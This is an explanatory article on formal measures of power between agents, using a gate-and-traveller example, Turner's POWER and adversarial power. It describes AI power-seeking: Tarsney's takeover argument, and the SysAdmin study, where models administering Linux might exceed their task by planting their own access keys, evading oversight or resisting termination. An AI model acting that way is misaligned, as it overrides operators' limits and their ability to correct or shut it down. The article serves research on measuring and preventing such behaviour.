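# Power and influence between agents: formal definitions, and whether agents pursue them

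## Agents, utilities and the meanings of power

Power between agents is one agent's ability to bring about outcomes in a world it shares with others, including what those others do and how well they fare. An agent is anything that chooses actions and that an observer can describe as preferring some outcomes to others, such as a person or a chess program. Political theorists have long argued over the concept of power. More recently, game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have tried to define it in a way that can be calculated. So have researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They have proposed several measures, which do not always agree.

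Much of the recent interest comes from AI safety. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes three ways a highly capable AI system that valued power might do great harm. It could succeed and leave humanity powerless, which may be a catastrophe in itself. It could use its power for final goals that are terrible for people. Or the best way for it to gain power might involve harming people, for instance killing them so that they can never threaten it. Tarsney defends only one premise of this argument and is unsure how much weight the argument as a whole deserves.

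People could also lose power without any takeover. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) considers an AI that can only give advice. Someone asks it for driving directions, finds that they are usually right and stops checking. A year later, the person follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. The person's goals have not changed, but they have lost the habit of overruling the advice. Oberman treats disempowerment as loss of power, and so has to define power before proving anything about losing it.

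California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI require developers to assess the risk of losing control of their systems. Yet Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, found no common definition of loss of control. The European code's use of the term can include a loss that people later reverse, while the International AI Safety Report limits it to cases with no clear path to regaining control. Without an agreed definition, officials may raise alarms over minor malfunctions and still miss early signs of a serious problem.

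*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put language models to work as administrators of a Linux computer and looked for power-seeking in the commands they issued. An administrator needs wide privileges, so having them does not prove that a model is seeking power. The paper defines power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned task requires. For example, a model asked to set up secure remote login goes beyond its task if it also adds its own key to the administrator's account so that it can always get back in. Even with this definition, the language models that graded the transcripts flagged too much, and the researchers had to revise the graders' instructions and correct the results against human annotations.

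A designer who wants to limit an AI's power, or protect people's, needs a still more precise definition of power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI system maximise human power. Their measure depends, roughly, on how many possible goals each person could attain, and it gives the most weight to the people with the least power. A system that maximises a formula will exploit whatever the formula leaves out, so mistakes in the definition will cause the system to behave wrongly.

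### The gate example and the language of games

A small example introduces the technical vocabulary. Two roads lead to a town. A gatekeeper opens or shuts a gate on the left road, and the right road has no gate. A traveller sees whether the gate is open and then chooses a road. The traveller gets 10 for taking the left road if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut, because they have to turn back. The right road always gives them 6.

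| | Traveller goes left | Traveller goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Gate open | 10 | 6 |
| Gate shut | 0 | 6 |

The entries are the traveller's utilities. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The sizes of the numbers matter when outcomes are uncertain, because an agent is usually assumed to maximise expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose fog hides the gate and the traveller thinks it is as likely to be open as shut. Going left then has an expected utility of 5, half of 10, so the traveller does better by going right for a certain 6. The two roads tie when the chance of an open gate is 60%.

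This assumption constrains how an agent pursues its goals, but not what those goals are. Tarsney adopts it but calls it substantive. It may fit real AI systems badly. In 2025, Tarsney thought language models were not very agent-like on their own, but were more agent-like inside software that turns a user's objective into a plan and carries it out.

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward at each step. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor of at most 1. With a factor of 0.9, a left road that took five steps longer than the right would be worth about 5.9 instead of 10, and the traveller would go right even if the gate were open. The basic example has no discounting.

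A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation. The traveller can meet two situations, an open gate and a shut one, and has two roads to choose from in each. That makes four policies, not counting those that choose at random. A policy covers even situations that never arise. If the gatekeeper always opens the gate, the traveller's policy still includes a choice of road for when it is shut, though nobody will see that choice made.

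The general model that contains all these parts is the Markov game. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) defines it by a number of players, a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for moving between states, a reward function for each player and a discount factor. At every step all the players act, and the current state and their joint action determine the probabilities of the next state. With a single player, the model is a Markov decision process. The gate example fits this form if the traveller waits at the first step while the gatekeeper acts, which changes the state to "gate open" or "gate shut". At the second step the gatekeeper waits, the traveller picks a road and collects a reward, and the game ends.

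A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest expected return, taking the other agents' policies as fixed. "Left if open, right if shut" is a best response to anything the gatekeeper does. When every agent's policy is a best response to all the others, the policies form a Nash equilibrium, and no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) works through a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players each get −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −6. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so both defect and get −5 each.

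To find an equilibrium of the gate game, we need to know the gatekeeper's payoffs, which the basic example doesn't specify. Suppose the gatekeeper earns a toll of 1 whenever the traveller takes the right road. Shutting the gate is then a best response to a sensible traveller, who goes right and gets 6. But there can also be an equilibrium with a stubborn traveller, whose policy is to go left whether or not the gate is open. The gatekeeper earns no toll from this traveller either way, so opening the gate is also a best response, and the traveller gets 10. Game theorists often discard equilibria of this kind, because the traveller's policy includes taking 0 at a shut gate when 6 is available, and a gatekeeper has little reason to believe it. The roads and payoffs are the same in both equilibria, but the first favours the gatekeeper and the second favours the traveller, so we can't always tell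 who has power from the rules of the game alone.

### Power to and power over

The gatekeeper has the power to open and shut a gate, and therefore has power over the traveller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces a tradition behind each of these two senses. Thomas Hobbes wrote of power as a person's present means to obtain some future good. This is "power to", a relation between an agent and outcomes. Max Weber and the political scientist Robert Dahl defined "power over", Weber as the probability of carrying out one's will in a social relationship despite resistance, and Dahl by what one person can get another to do. Some theorists treat power over as one kind of power to, the capacity to impose one's will on others. Others hold that the two are different concepts and should not be merged.

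Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, takes the first side and adds that people need others' help to do much of what they can do. On this account, theorists who reduce all social power to power over others have confused social power with the capacity to overcome resistance. The traveller, for example, has the power to get 10 only while the gatekeeper cooperates, and can be sure of only 6 if the gatekeeper is bent on obstruction. A measure of "power to" therefore has to assume something about how other agents will behave. Oberman assumes the worst case and defines a person's power as what the person can still guarantee whatever the AI advises.

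Power over also has two sides, influence over another agent's choices and influence over its welfare. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (2024) describes power as one agent's influence and control over another's decision-making and utility, and several of the social-science definitions that De Luca collects mention choices, welfare or both. In the gate example the two occur together, since shutting the gate changes the traveller's road and lowers the payoff. They can also occur separately. If the right-hand road were worth 9.9, shutting the gate would still send the traveller to that road but would barely lower the payoff. If the traveller sets off to the left in fog, unable to see the gate, the gatekeeper determines whether the payoff is 10 or 0 but has no effect on the choice of road.

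On some definitions, power can also exist without anyone using it. Under a definition like Dahl's, which looks to actual exercise, a gatekeeper who has opened the gate every morning for twenty years has exercised little power over the traveller. Steven Lukes came to hold that power is a potential its owner may never use, and on this view the gatekeeper has had power all along. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination (2018) describes a live dispute over whether one can dominate others merely by having power. Oberman thinks one can, following Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree while they are exposed to someone else's arbitrary will.

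Whether a definition concerns outcomes or capacities affects which real cases count as a loss of power. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, uses an outcome-based definition. It counts people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or their value judgments and actions do not fit their own values. On this view, someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars and relies on GPS has lost nothing that matters. Oberman's driver, by contrast, loses power as the habit of following directions grows, even if every recommended turn is right.

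Power held looks like the more useful notion for preventing harm, because by the time a system uses its power it may be too late to take it away. It is also harder to observe, since a gate that stays open for twenty years looks the same whether or not it has a lock. A researcher who wants to know what an agent could do therefore needs a model of the situation, or an experiment that gives the agent a reason to do it. Sharma and colleagues faced a related limit, because chat logs rarely show a user's values or later actions. They mostly rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user, rather than whether it had done so.

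### Wanting power

Whether an agent wants power, and why, are separate questions. An agent pursues power instrumentally when it values power as a means to something else, and intrinsically when it values power for itself. The gatekeeper who shuts the gate to collect a toll pursues power instrumentally, while one who enjoys making travellers change course pursues it intrinsically. The two may behave identically while the toll exists, but if it were abolished, only the second would still have a reason to shut the gate.

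Worries about AI mostly concern power sought as a means to other goals. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, including power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power-seeking as a tendency to keep options open and gather resources whatever the goal, which doesn't require the system to "want" power as a human might. But agents may not pursue everything that would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of a person's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue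 it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Evidence that power would help with many goals is not evidence that agents would go that far to get it.

Whether an agent seeks power instrumentally or intrinsically also affects the remedy. Removing the toll does nothing about a gatekeeper who likes control; that would require changing the gatekeeper's utility function. Tests often don't reveal which motive is present. The tasks in *SysAdmin* make extra privileges helpful but unnecessary. A model might take them because they could help with the next task or because its training had rewarded taking them, and Azarm and colleagues' definition counts both cases.

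### Four questions about the gate

Li and Dennis remark that power "resists formalization", and they make no claim about how it should be defined. The formal measures that they and others have built address four different questions, and the gate example is simple enough that we can ask all four about it.

"Power to" concerns how many goals an agent could achieve. A traveller at an open gate can see whichever of two roads they wish, but at a shut gate they can see only one. We can ask how much of this power an agent has even when no other agents are present.

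One meaning of power is how much an agent can change another's utility. In this sense, the gatekeeper's importance depends on how much the traveller stands to lose, and therefore on how good the right road is.

Power can also mean how much one agent can change another's choices. In the gate example, this depends on whether the traveller sees the gate and acts differently because of it. The size of the payoffs matters only insofar as it affects what the traveller does.

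Power can also mean how far an agent's preferences decide the outcome. We can test this by imagining that the gatekeeper wanted the opposite and checking whether the traveller would end up on a different road. A gatekeeper who must open and shut the gate by a fixed timetable sends travellers left and right as much as any other gatekeeper does, but has no power in this sense.

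## Power as the ability to achieve many goals

How much an obstacle limits an agent depends on the agent's goal, so Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed a measure called POWER that averages over many possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines POWER for one agent acting alone. The definition starts from philosophers' dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

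### From one goal to many

In a Markov decision process, a reward function R gives a number to each state and represents one goal. The agent's optimal value at a state s, written V*(s), is the highest expected return that any policy can earn from s under R. Averaging the optimal value at s over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions extends this measure to many goals.

In the gate example, suppose each road's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, with a shut road worth 0. At a shut gate, the traveller can only take the right road, whose reward averages 1/2. At an open gate, the traveller takes the better of the two roads. The better reward is below x only when both rewards are, which has probability x², and integrating 1 − x² from 0 to 1 gives an average of 2/3. So in its simplest form, which ignores time, the traveller's POWER is 2/3 with the gate open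 and 1/2 with it shut. A third open road would raise it to 3/4. With n open roads it is n/(n + 1), so each new road adds less than the one before.

The traveller learns the goal before picking a road. If the traveller had to pick first, either road would be worth 1/2 on average and opening the gate would add nothing. POWER therefore reflects the value of being able to fit one's actions to one's goal.

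When rewards arrive over time, the average optimal value has two faults. Suppose the traveller receives a random reward for standing at the gate, then stays at the end of the chosen road and collects its reward at every later step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the later steps have a combined weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The average optimal value is then 1/2 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5 at an open gate and 1/2 + 9 × 1/2 = 5 at a shut one. With γ at 0.99, these values are 66.5 and 50.

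One fault is the 1/2 for standing at the gate. The traveller is already there and can do nothing about that reward, so Turner and colleagues subtract it. The other is that the totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1, although the traveller's choices stay the same. The weights on future rewards add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average on the scale of a single reward. With both corrections, the definition is

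POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. With γ at 0.9, the traveller's 6.5 becomes 6/9 and the 5 becomes 4.5/9. These are 2/3 and 1/2 again, and the same holds for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

Discounting still affects POWER if the agent can't settle wherever it likes. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can stay at home or visit a neighbouring state, from which it must return at the next step. If the neighbouring state is better, the agent can be there only every other step. The agent's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This is between the 1/2 of an agent stuck in one state and the 2/3 of an agent free to settle in either.

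They also prove that reversible changes have little effect on a patient agent's POWER. If an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, a traveller who could open the gate unaided would lose at most 0.01 by finding it shut, so the lock accounts for nearly all of the difference between 2/3 and 1/2.

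An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. This definition doesn't settle whether taking the action that seeks more POWER would serve an agent's particular goal. The paper's title refers to theorems on that question.

### Other agents as part of the situation

For an agent alone in a Markov decision process, the current state determines what it can achieve. In a game, the other players' behaviour matters too. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 post by Jacob Stavrianos and Turner, defines an agent's POWER by how well it could do if the other players' strategies, whatever they are, stayed fixed. In a team project, for example, a member's POWER is highest if the others carry out every instruction, lowest if they sabotage the work, and usually in between, because the others have their own aims. Turner had first thought of defining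 power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, which is close to Oberman's worst-case guarantee, but came to think this was wrong.

The setting is a Bayesian game, in which players have private information about themselves. Each player i first receives a random type tᵢ, which here represents the player's goal. Everyone knows the probabilities of the types, but each player sees only its own type. Then all the players act simultaneously. A player's reward depends on its own type and on everyone's actions. A strategy σᵢ specifies which action player i takes for each type, possibly at random, and σ₋ᵢ denotes the strategies of all the other players.

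Suppose player i has type tᵢ and considers action aᵢ. Its expected reward, fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ), averages over the types the others may have and the actions their strategies may pick. Game theorists call this interim expected utility, because the player already knows its own type but not the others'. Then

POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

where the maximum is over player i's actions and the average is over its types. It is the simple form of POWER again, except that the rewards now depend on what the other players do.

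The gate in fog fits this model, because the traveller can't see what the gatekeeper has done. If the gatekeeper always opens the gate, the traveller's POWER is 2/3, and if he always shuts it, 1/2. If he tosses a coin, the left road is worth half its reward on average. The traveller then takes it only when half its reward is more than the right road's reward, and POWER is 13/24, or about 0.54. Without fog, the traveller could look at the gate before choosing, and POWER would be 7/12, or about 0.58. Information about other agents adds to POWER, even when their behaviour stays the same.

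The formula does not include player i's own strategy. POWER measures how well a player could do, so a player who plays badly has as much POWER as one who plays well in the same position.

### The constant-sum theorem

In a constant-sum game, such as chess, the players' rewards add up to the same number c in every outcome, so any gain for one player is a loss for the others. Stavrianos and Turner prove that in such a game the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

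The proof is short. Fix a player and one of its types. Against the others' strategies, the player's best action earns at least as much as whatever its own strategy does:

max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ E[fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)], with aᵢ on the right chosen by σᵢ

Averaging both sides over the player's types turns the left side into POWER(i, σ) and the right side into the player's expected reward from the game. So no player's POWER is less than its expected reward. The players' rewards total c in every outcome, so their expected rewards also total c, and their POWER totals at least c. It totals exactly c only if every player's strategy is a best response for every type that can occur, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a Bayesian game.

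In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the sides agree and loses 1 if they differ, so c is 0. Suppose both always show heads. The matcher gets 1 and could not do better. The other player gets −1 but would get 1 by switching to tails. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, and the sum is 2. If both instead choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can gain by changing strategy, and each has a POWER of 0.

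| Chance of heads, both players | Matcher's expected reward | Matcher's POWER | Other player's POWER | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player's POWER here depends only on how predictable the opponent is. Away from equilibrium, a player's POWER exceeds their expected reward by the amount they could gain by changing strategy alone. The players' total POWER exceeds c by the sum of these gains.

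The researcher Adam Shimi, commenting on Stavrianos and Turner's post, was "a bit underwhelmed". Shimi wrote that playing a constant-sum game better obviously makes it harder for the others to get what they want, and that neither the definition nor the theorem added any insight. Turner replied that the result had not been obvious beforehand. Turner had expected the players' POWER to sum to a constant whatever they did, and did not believe the theorem when Stavrianos first proposed it. Turner added that the theorem expressed an old intuition, that agents with opposed goals can gain power only at each other's expense, in the same terms as the results for single agents. After rereading the proof, Shimi realised that POWER measures how well each player could do if everything else stayed fixed, rather than who will win. Shimi was then "a bit more excited" and suggested explaining the mistaken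 intuition in the post.

Shimi had a point about the mathematics, because the proof uses the constant sum only at the last step. In any game, the players' POWER adds up to at least their total expected reward, with equality at a Nash equilibrium. In a constant-sum game, the total expected reward is fixed. So the theorem mostly restates a fact about rewards in terms of POWER, and it is mainly useful for showing how the definition behaves.

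Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total POWER is greatest when everyone plays worst, and suggested measuring "useful power" instead, meaning each player's share of the total. Turner answered that this would force a constant sum on a quantity that really does vary, and that players who are harder to exploit do leave one another less POWER. They did not reach agreement. Kokotajlo's worry seems right about the total, at least. When both players always show heads, each has a POWER of 1, but they can't both win. Each player's POWER is calculated with the other's strategy held fixed, so the sum counts opportunities that the players could never take together.

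### Is power scarce?

Stavrianos and Turner draw a broader principle from the theorem, one they call power-scarcity: in games with several agents, when one player gains POWER, another tends to lose it. They also suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. The theorem only partly supports this.

Better play by one player can increase the total POWER. Suppose the matcher always shows heads and the other player tosses a fair coin. The matcher's POWER is 0 and the other player's is 1, so the total is 1. If the other player then switches to always showing tails, that player's reward rises from 0 to 1. But this player is now predictable too, so the matcher's POWER rises to 1 and the total to 2. The total is guaranteed to equal c only when neither player can gain by changing strategy.

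The theorem also has little bearing on how POWER moves from one player to another. In a two-player constant-sum game, each player's expected reward is the same in every equilibrium, and so is their POWER. One player can gain POWER at the other's expense only if the game changes, for instance because someone captures a resource and the rewards still add up to c.

A constant sum is also a demanding condition when players can have many different goals, because the rewards must add up to c for every possible combination of types. If types were drawn independently, one player's type could change while the others stayed the same. The total would still have to be c, so that player's rewards could not depend on its type. Goals can therefore vary only if they vary together, as when a coin toss decides which player is the matcher. This limits the theorem to players who are opposed whatever their goals,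 and excludes two agents with unrelated goals, the case Stavrianos most hoped to reach. In the comments, Stavrianos wrote that a general version would give a reason to expect an AI with goals roughly unrelated to human ones to compete with people for POWER. When asked whether scarcity held outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos called it a conjecture.

It can fail. For example, a gatekeeper who collects no toll and doesn't care which way people go can open the gate and raise the traveller's POWER from 1/2 to 2/3 without losing anything.

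At the opposite extreme from constant-sum games, all the players receive the same reward. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that each player's POWER would then be as high as possible, but that also requires good coordination. Suppose two friends get 10 each if both go to the beach, 1 each if both go to the station and 0 if they go to different places. Both going to the station is a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by going to the beach alone. Each then has a POWER of 1, though both could have received 10.

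Most games lie between these extremes. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), tries to measure how far players' interests agree, as a step towards a general law of scarcity. Its alignment score α is the highest total utility the players can get from any single outcome, minus the total they would get if each had their own favourite outcome. The score is 0 when one outcome is best for every player, and negative otherwise.

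Matching pennies scores 0 − 2 = −2. The Prisoner's Dilemma from De Luca's paper also scores −2, because mutual cooperation gives a total of −2 and each player's favourite outcome gives that player 0. The two games tie even though only the prisoners can both gain by cooperating. The follow-up reports the same tie with other payoffs and attributes it to the arbitrary sizes of the rewards. The gate game with a toll of 1 scores −1, since the best total is 10 and the players' payoffs from their favourite outcomes add up to 11. The traveller loses 4 whenever the gatekeeper shuts the gate, even though a score of −1 looks like mild disagreement.

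The score also ignores which strategies people actually play, so one very unlikely but hugely valuable outcome, such as winning a lottery, can change it drastically. Another measure considered in the post, the covariance of the players' utilities, does depend on their strategies, but it is 0 whenever nobody acts at random, however opposed the players are. The post leaves open how this all connects to POWER-scarcity.

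### What POWER depends on

A state's POWER depends on the chosen distribution of goals, and with the right choice almost any state can have the most. Turner and colleagues point out that even a dead end has the most POWER if the only goal considered is to be there. They therefore compare states across relabelled versions of the same goals. Suppose one junction leads only to a lake, and another leads to a wood or a hill. If only the lake carries a reward, the junction with one exit has more POWER. If the reward is at the wood or the hill instead, the junction with two exits has more, so it has more POWER in two of the three versions. In general, if one state offers a relabelled copy of another's options, perhaps with some extra ones, it has more POWER under at least as many relabellings as the other does. This makes "more options" precise without choosing a distribution, but it doesn't show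 which goals real agents are likely to have.

POWER is also measured in units of reward. If we express the traveller's rewards in pence rather than pounds, the traveller's POWER goes up a hundredfold and the gatekeeper's stays the same. Comparing or adding two agents' POWER therefore makes sense only if their rewards share a scale. POWER can also be positive even when an agent has no control. At a shut gate, the traveller has no real choice but still has a POWER of 1/2, because the one remaining road is sometimes a good one. The difference in an agent's POWER between two situations is more informative than its POWER in either one.

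A goal in this mathematics also need not match what a trained AI system wants. The copy of Stavrianos's post on Turner's website now opens with a warning that the post treats reward functions as specifying goals, which Turner has come to regard as a serious misconception about how AI training works. Turner now thinks that rewards during training shape a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming what the system pursues. The theorem still holds, but anyone applying POWER to a trained system needs evidence about the system's goals beyond the rewards its designers used.

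With several agents, we also need to know the others' strategies to calculate an agent's POWER. Shimi noted that inferring them is a difficult new problem, which the older idea of withstanding everyone's best efforts avoids. Assuming a Nash equilibrium helps only if there is just one, or if they all give the same POWER values. In the toll game, with the traveller's payoffs fixed at 10 and 6, the values differ between equilibria. When the gatekeeper shuts the gate on a sensible traveller, the traveller's POWER is 6 and the gatekeeper's is 1. When the gatekeeper opens it for a stubborn traveller, the traveller's is 10 and the gatekeeper's is 0. At any equilibrium, a player's POWER equals the reward they expect to get, so it can't explain why one equilibrium came about rather than another.

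Holding strategies fixed also leaves out the advantage an agent can gain by limiting its own options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose a driver who swerves alone gets −1 and a driver who crashes gets −10. Against an opponent who always drives straight, a driver's POWER is −1, since swerving is the best reply. Tearing off the steering wheel lowers it to −10. But an opponent who sees the wheel come off will swerve, so the driver wins by giving up an option. A model with successive moves could capture part of this, because the opponent's fixed strategy could include a response to a missing wheel. Stavrianos and Turner planned such an extension. Turner also considered agents who benefit merely because others predict that they will commit themselves, but left that problem out of scope.

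POWER does not identify whom an agent has power over, which is its biggest omission for anyone interested in power between agents. The traveller's POWER falls from 2/3 to 1/2 whether a gatekeeper or a fallen tree blocks the left road. The gatekeeper's own POWER reflects control over the traveller only if the goals we consider are about the traveller. Suppose they are, and the gatekeeper's reward for each road the traveller might take is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the traveller goes left whenever the gate is open, the gatekeeper can decide which road the traveller takes and has a POWER of 2/3. If the traveller always goes right, the gatekeeper's POWER is 1/2. If the gatekeeper's possible goals concern only its lunch, being able to lock the gate does not increase its POWER. Turner (2022) acknowledges in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that there was still no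 formal account of whether, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

Stavrianos tried a complementary measure in *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* (2021). IMPACT is how far an agent's action shifts the expected value of a chosen outcome, given what the agent knew when it acted. The outcome can be another player's reward, so this measure does identify who is affected. For example, if a gatekeeper tosses a coin to decide whether to open the gate on the left road, a traveller who sets off down that road in fog has an expected reward of 5. Opening the gate raises that by 5, and shutting it lowers it by 5. But IMPACT compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour, so an action that was certain in advance has no IMPACT. A gatekeeper who always shuts the gate has an IMPACT of zero, even though the traveller can never use the left road.

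## Power as the ability to change another agent's utility

A gatekeeper who always opens the gate has an IMPACT of zero, yet could turn a traveller away at any time. Li and Dennis measure this ability with one-step adversarial power, the amount by which agent j could lower agent i's expected return by acting against i for a single step. They wanted a measure they could calculate while training cooperative agents and penalise when it grew too large, so they studied only influence on reward.

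### One hostile step

Suppose the agents follow policies π and the game is in state s. Agent j's power over agent i is then

power(i, j | s, π) = r + E[Uᵢ(s′, π)] − min (r\* + E[Uᵢ(s\*, π)])

where the minimum is over the actions open to j. The reward r is what i receives at this step if everyone follows their policy, s′ is the state that comes next, and E[Uᵢ(s′, π)] is the return i can expect from there on. Inside the brackets, r\* and s\* are the reward and next state if j takes some other action instead. The minimum picks the action that leaves i with the least. Everyone else, including i, keeps to their policy throughout, and j goes back to its own policy after the one step. The formula omits the discount factor, though the paper's algorithm applies it to the later returns.

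The hostile act lasts one step, but its effects can last longer. In the cooking game Li and Dennis use for experiments, nobody can take an ingredient out of a pot, so a player who drops a tomato into a partner's onion soup ruins it and lowers the partner's later return.

In the gate example, suppose the gatekeeper's policy is to open the gate, and the traveller goes left if it is open and right if it is shut. The traveller expects 10. If the gatekeeper shuts the gate just this once, the traveller sees it, goes right and gets 6, so the gatekeeper's power is 4. If the traveller has to commit to the left road before seeing the gate, shutting it leaves them with 0, so the gatekeeper's power is 10. With the same lock, the gatekeeper also has a power of 10 over a traveller who sees the shut gate and goes left anyway, and 0 over one who always goes right.

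An agent can affect another agent's payoff and still have no power over that agent in this sense. If every action open to j lowers i's utility by 10, j's choice makes no difference to i and the formula gives 0. Li and Dennis illustrate this with a game in which one player gets −10, −9 or −8 depending only on that player's own move, so the opponent has no power over that player. They treat a loss that follows from all of j's actions as inevitable, and note that definitions of blame have similar difficulties.

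By the same reasoning, an agent that is already doing its worst has no adversarial power, because it can't make things any worse. A gatekeeper who always shuts the gate leaves the traveller with 6, and a hostile step would also leave them with 6. This makes the measure a poor way to find out who is oppressing whom, but it suits Li and Dennis's purpose, which is to protect a team when a member breaks down, comes under an attacker's control or acquires new incentives.

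### Choosing how exposed to be

Li and Dennis use the Attack-Defense game to show that agents can limit the power others have over them. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only the row player's payoffs.

| Row player's choice | Column player chooses X | Column player chooses Y | Column player chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both players choose X, each gets 3 and neither gains by switching alone. But the column player could reduce the row player's payoff from 3 to 0 by switching to Z, so the column player has a power of 3 over the row player. If the row player chooses Y instead, they get 2 whatever the column player does, so the column player's power is 0. The row player gives up 1 to avoid a possible loss of 3. The column player's power is also 0 if the row player chooses Z, but only because the row player then has nothing to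 lose.

The column player who switches from X to Z loses 3 to take 3 from another player, but the formula for adversarial power leaves out the attacker's loss. Leaving it out makes sense if the concern is a broken or hijacked teammate, whose behaviour doesn't depend on its own payoff. If we are confident that the other player is sensible and selfish, adversarial power overstates the danger.

In a larger version of the game, the players can buy protection in stages. The table shows a player's payoff for each option if the other player cooperates and if they attack.

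| Option | Other cooperates | Other attacks | Other's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each step down the table lowers the player's own utility by 0.5. The first step reduces the other player's power by 2.5 and the last by only 0.5, so a little caution gives more protection per unit of utility lost than complete safety does.

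### Longer attacks and joint attacks

Measuring power over a single step can understate what a determined opponent could do. Suppose the traveller uses the road every day. The traveller loses 4 if the gatekeeper shuts the gate for one day, but 120, ignoring discounting, if the gatekeeper keeps it shut for thirty days.

This measure may miss harm that takes two steps to carry out. Suppose the gatekeeper has to fetch a padlock at one step and fasten it at the next, and normally puts away any padlock they are holding. With one hostile step, the gatekeeper can fetch the padlock, but they then return to normal and put it away, so their power at the start is 0. It would be 4 if they already had the padlock in hand, but that never happens in ordinary play. Li and Dennis leave deviations of more than one step to future work.

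The formula also measures the power of only one opponent at a time. If two gatekeepers each have a key that opens the gate, neither can stop the traveller alone, so each has a power of 0. Together they could keep the gate shut and lower the traveller's utility by 4. In experiments with more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the others' individual powers over each agent, and they leave open whether there is a better way to combine them. Any such combination would miss the gatekeepers' joint power, because their individual powers are both 0.

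Calculating adversarial power requires knowing the agents' policies, the victim's rewards and what would have happened if j had acted differently. Li and Dennis find out the last of these by resetting a simulator to the same state and running it again with another action. For an exact answer, they tried every action and played each game to the end, which was so slow that they did it only once every several hundred rounds of training. They suggest that a program might learn to predict the results instead. Nobody can reset a real office or town, so measuring adversarial power there would depend on how good such predictions were.

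### What a person can secure against an adviser

Oberman studies harm that builds up over a long relationship. At each step of the model, a person follows an AI adviser's message with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance on the adviser then changes:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. If reliance starts at 0 and never fades, two messages with an η of 0.1 raise it to 0.1 and then to 0.19. The second message adds less because reliance is already closer to its maximum.

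With reliance in the model, we can write the guarantee that Oberman takes as a person's power as a formula. For a utility function u, a state x and a level of reliance ε,

W(u, x, ε) = max min V(u, x, ε)

where V is the person's expected return, the maximum is over the person's policies and the minimum is over everything the adviser might say. The definition holds ε fixed, so it describes the person's position at one moment. The person's power is the whole collection of these guaranteed values, one for each possible utility function. One situation gives a person more power than another only if it guarantees at least as much for every utility function.

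This avoids having to choose a distribution of goals, as POWER requires. Oberman also objects that POWER counts good luck as power. The drawback of this approach is that many situations have no ranking. For example, neither a rich person who can't leave the house nor a poor person who can travel anywhere ranks above the other, because each has something the other lacks.

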